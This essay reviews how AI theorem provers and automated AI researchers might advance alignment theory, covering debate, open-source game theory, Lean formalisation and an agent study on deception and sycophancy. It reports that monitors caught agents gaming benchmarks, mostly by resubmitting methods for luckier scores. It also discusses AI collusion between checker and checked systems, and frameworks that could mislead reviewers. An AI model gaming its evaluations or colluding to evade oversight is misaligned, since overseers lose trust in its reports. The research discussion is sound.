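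Thinking of this criterion was arguably the main achievement, but the team also had to prove that some computable algorithm meets it and that anything meeting it has many good properties, such as trusting its own reasoning. *Logical Induction* (2016) runs to more than a hundred pages, much of it proofs. If those proofs took even three months, a perfect prover would have saved more time on this one result than Bob allows for MIRI's whole history. The dialogue is undated, though, so Yudkowsky may have written Bob's lines before the team had the result.

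Another case comes from open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other's code before they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof within the same limit that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, but they couldn't determine what happens when a DupocBot meets a CupodBot.

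In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled this with a transposition argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping C and D throughout turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, and vice versa. Suppose DupocBot found a short proof that CupodBot cooperates, and so cooperated. Swapping C and D in that proof would give an equally short proof that DupocBot defects. DupocBot can't do both, so if the proof system is sound and treats the two letters alike, there is no such proof and DupocBot defects. For the same reason, CupodBot never finds a proof that DupocBot will defect, so it cooperates and does badly.

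In this case researchers had a definite question for about four years, not seven days. Some of the delay still came from making the statement precise, because Duclaux and colleagues had to specify a concrete proof system before they could count a proof's length exactly. They disclose using generative AI tools, but that alone doesn't show that an AI found the argument.

Research on AI debate also has statements that a theorem prover could work on now. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a human judge to settle alone, and developers hope that the honest side has the advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes open problems about debate in *Computational Complexity Theory*. One concerns a protocol where one AI argues for a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The existing proof that a good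 estimator exists uses an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

Another question in the same item is whether the theorem uses the right definition of a stable argument. Of the ten problems about improving debate, perhaps three could be given to a prover once somebody had written them in Lean. Most of the others require a new protocol, or a way to formalise an intuition, such as the idea that accidental mistakes do less harm than deliberate ones. If researchers' time were divided in the same way, which is only a guess, *p* would be about 30%.

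Bob's calculation also leaves out how a prover might help people find statements to prove. Researchers often discover that a definition is bad by trying to prove something with it. In the work on corrigibility, for example, they found that an indifferent agent would neglect the wire to its own shutdown button. If a machine could show within minutes that a definition is contradictory, or that an obviously harmful system satisfies it, researchers could discard it and try another. This seems likely to save more than a month in ten years, provided they have definitions to try.

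### A second chance for theory

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from shortly after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, takes much the same view of the bottleneck as Bob but is far more hopeful. It predicted that within months, models would be able to write Lean proofs at a nearly superhuman level. Lean gives developers a clean training signal, so this ability would probably improve faster than general planning. For a while, researchers could have a very good mathematician on demand without an equally capable AI agent. Progress in alignment theory would then depend on how well people could ask questions.

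The author wanted researchers to spend the next two or three months agreeing on formal definitions and each writing down 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would waste the first weeks deciding what to ask. The author also wanted them to insist on Lean proofs, because models tended to hide the gaps in informal ones.

One commenter broadly agreed but thought the period could last several years. Another asked where to find the question bank. The author replied that it didn't exist because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". After a few weeks of learning Lean, the author had found that nobody had formalised most of the necessary objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (outcomes where no player gains by changing strategy alone). The author, an undergraduate, started a project to define them, but it grew too large to handle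 alone once winter break ended.

The post was right about the direction of progress but too early. AI systems began proving research-level theorems in large numbers in 2026, by which time general models could also run long projects with dozens of subagents. If there was a period when AI systems were brilliant provers but poor agents, it was short. But the advice to prepare a list of questions doesn't depend on how long that period lasted. The list would be just as useful now, and more people have access to a prover that could work through it.

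Autoformalisation has also made the missing definitions easier to write, but people still have to agree on them and check them. Half of the human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark turned out to be flawed. Those were for short programs, and a stable debate is harder to define correctly than a sorted list.

### What researchers have formalised and solved

Work on formalising alignment theory began before the post. In November 2023 Geoffrey Irving announced, in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a Lean proof of a theorem about debate, which he called "fairly simple" and a baby step. The terms "completeness 3/5" and "soundness 3/5" mean that the debate gives the right result with probability 3/5 for true and false claims respectively. Any probability above 1/2 is enough, because people can repeat the debate and take the majority result. If each of 101 independent debates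 is right with probability 3/5, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised much more in Lean, including their proof system and the theorems about DupocBot. They believe their work is the first formalisation of this kind of game theory with limits on proof length. Where a result depends on an open question about proof length, they state that dependence in the Lean theorem. The subject matters for alignment because developers may use one AI to check another, and cooperation between the two could then mean collusion. In the team's experiments, programs with more information about each other cooperated more.

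*Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) also reports progress in a neighbouring subject, the theory of machine learning. It describes ArtificialTheorems, a Lean library that includes a proof that stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, converges under certain conditions. The library could be a foundation for alignment theorems, but it contains nothing about a trained system's goals.

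There are few results specific to alignment. There seems to be no public Lean version of logical induction, and no public report of an AI solving any problem on AISI's list, which includes the computational no-coincidence conjecture that ARC published. AISI and ARC both keep their questions in ordinary mathematical prose, and nobody appears to run the shared Lean question bank that the 2024 post called for.

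The absence of solutions doesn't show that provers can't do this kind of mathematics. Few people work on alignment theory, and some of them may be using provers without announcing it. The absence would be more informative if somebody had run a strong prover on the whole list and published the failures, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did with 353 of Erdős's problems.

A model's failure to solve a problem may only reflect how someone asked. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* is by a computer scientist who posed two open problems with applications to AI in 2015. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made some progress on them but solved neither. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then got the same model to solve one of them. This is some evidence that provers can help with problems close to those in alignment theory, at least once a person has stated them clearly.

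### Definitions suggested by an AI

If people are slow to find the right statements, they could ask an AI for those too. *Using LLM's for AI Foundation research* proposes using AI to search for interesting mathematics, assuming that many alignment problems have solutions that are simple in the way logical induction is. Its author warns that efficient designs for a dangerous AI might also be simple, so the search could find one. The results should therefore go to people who won't rush to run any code they contain.

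Bob worried that a hostile machine could hide a trap in a framework it suggested. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research done by AI systems could badly mislead people even if no system is trying to. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Judging whether a definition captures what people mean by honesty is fuzzy. It may also be hard to supervise, meaning that people's judgements about it are systematically wrong.

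An AI trained on human approval will tend to suggest definitions that look right to reviewers. The remaining mistakes, which a proof checker won't catch, will be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing, and they may not resemble mistakes a person would make.

The shared mistakes could also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose researchers have ten theorems, each of which would be enough to show that a system is honest, and each has a 10% chance of resting on a bad definition. The probability that all ten rest on bad definitions is one in ten billion if the chances are independent, but 10% if all ten use the same AI-suggested definition.

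Bowkis and colleagues compare this to the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They had time to correct their mistake, but developers who deployed a misaligned AI because of a bad framework might not get another chance.

Definitions written by people need testing as well. AISI's first guess at a definition of honesty is roughly that no small circuit can do much better than chance at telling an AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The idea is presumably that an AI that knew it was wrong would give some detectable sign. Taken alone, this definition might count an AI that is always wrong as honest, because it has no correct answers to tell apart from the incorrect ones. Researchers could test a definition by asking a prover to show that various bad systems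 meet it. They would still have to think of the bad systems, or recognise one when the prover produced it.

A definition can influence a field for longer than the theorem it was written for. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says the real innovation in one of his papers was two definitions, not the main theorem, and that the language they introduced ended up in a 700-page book by other people. If alignment researchers adopted a convenient framework from an AI, they might build on it for years before anyone looked at it again, which is a reason to examine its definitions before proving hundreds of theorems with them.

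### Progress by experiment

AI systems have made more measurable progress on alignment by running experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to tricks that get round a model's safeguards.

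For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared their results. A separate program tested each model on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. For example, a model that was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, while one that closed a fifth on all three scored 20%.

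The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

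In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten problems to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

None of this work required a formal definition of deception. Benchmarks gave the agents an automatic score to improve, filling the role that Lean has in mathematics, but they are less reliable than Lean. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. That wouldn't work with a proof checker, which gives the same verdict every time. In both cases people choose what to measure or prove, and Bowkis and colleagues would classify that choice as a fuzzy task.

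Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that a problem nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents can't work on it. Theory may be more useful for such problems. For example, researchers found the Löbian obstacle with pencil and paper, years before anyone had an AI that could build a successor.
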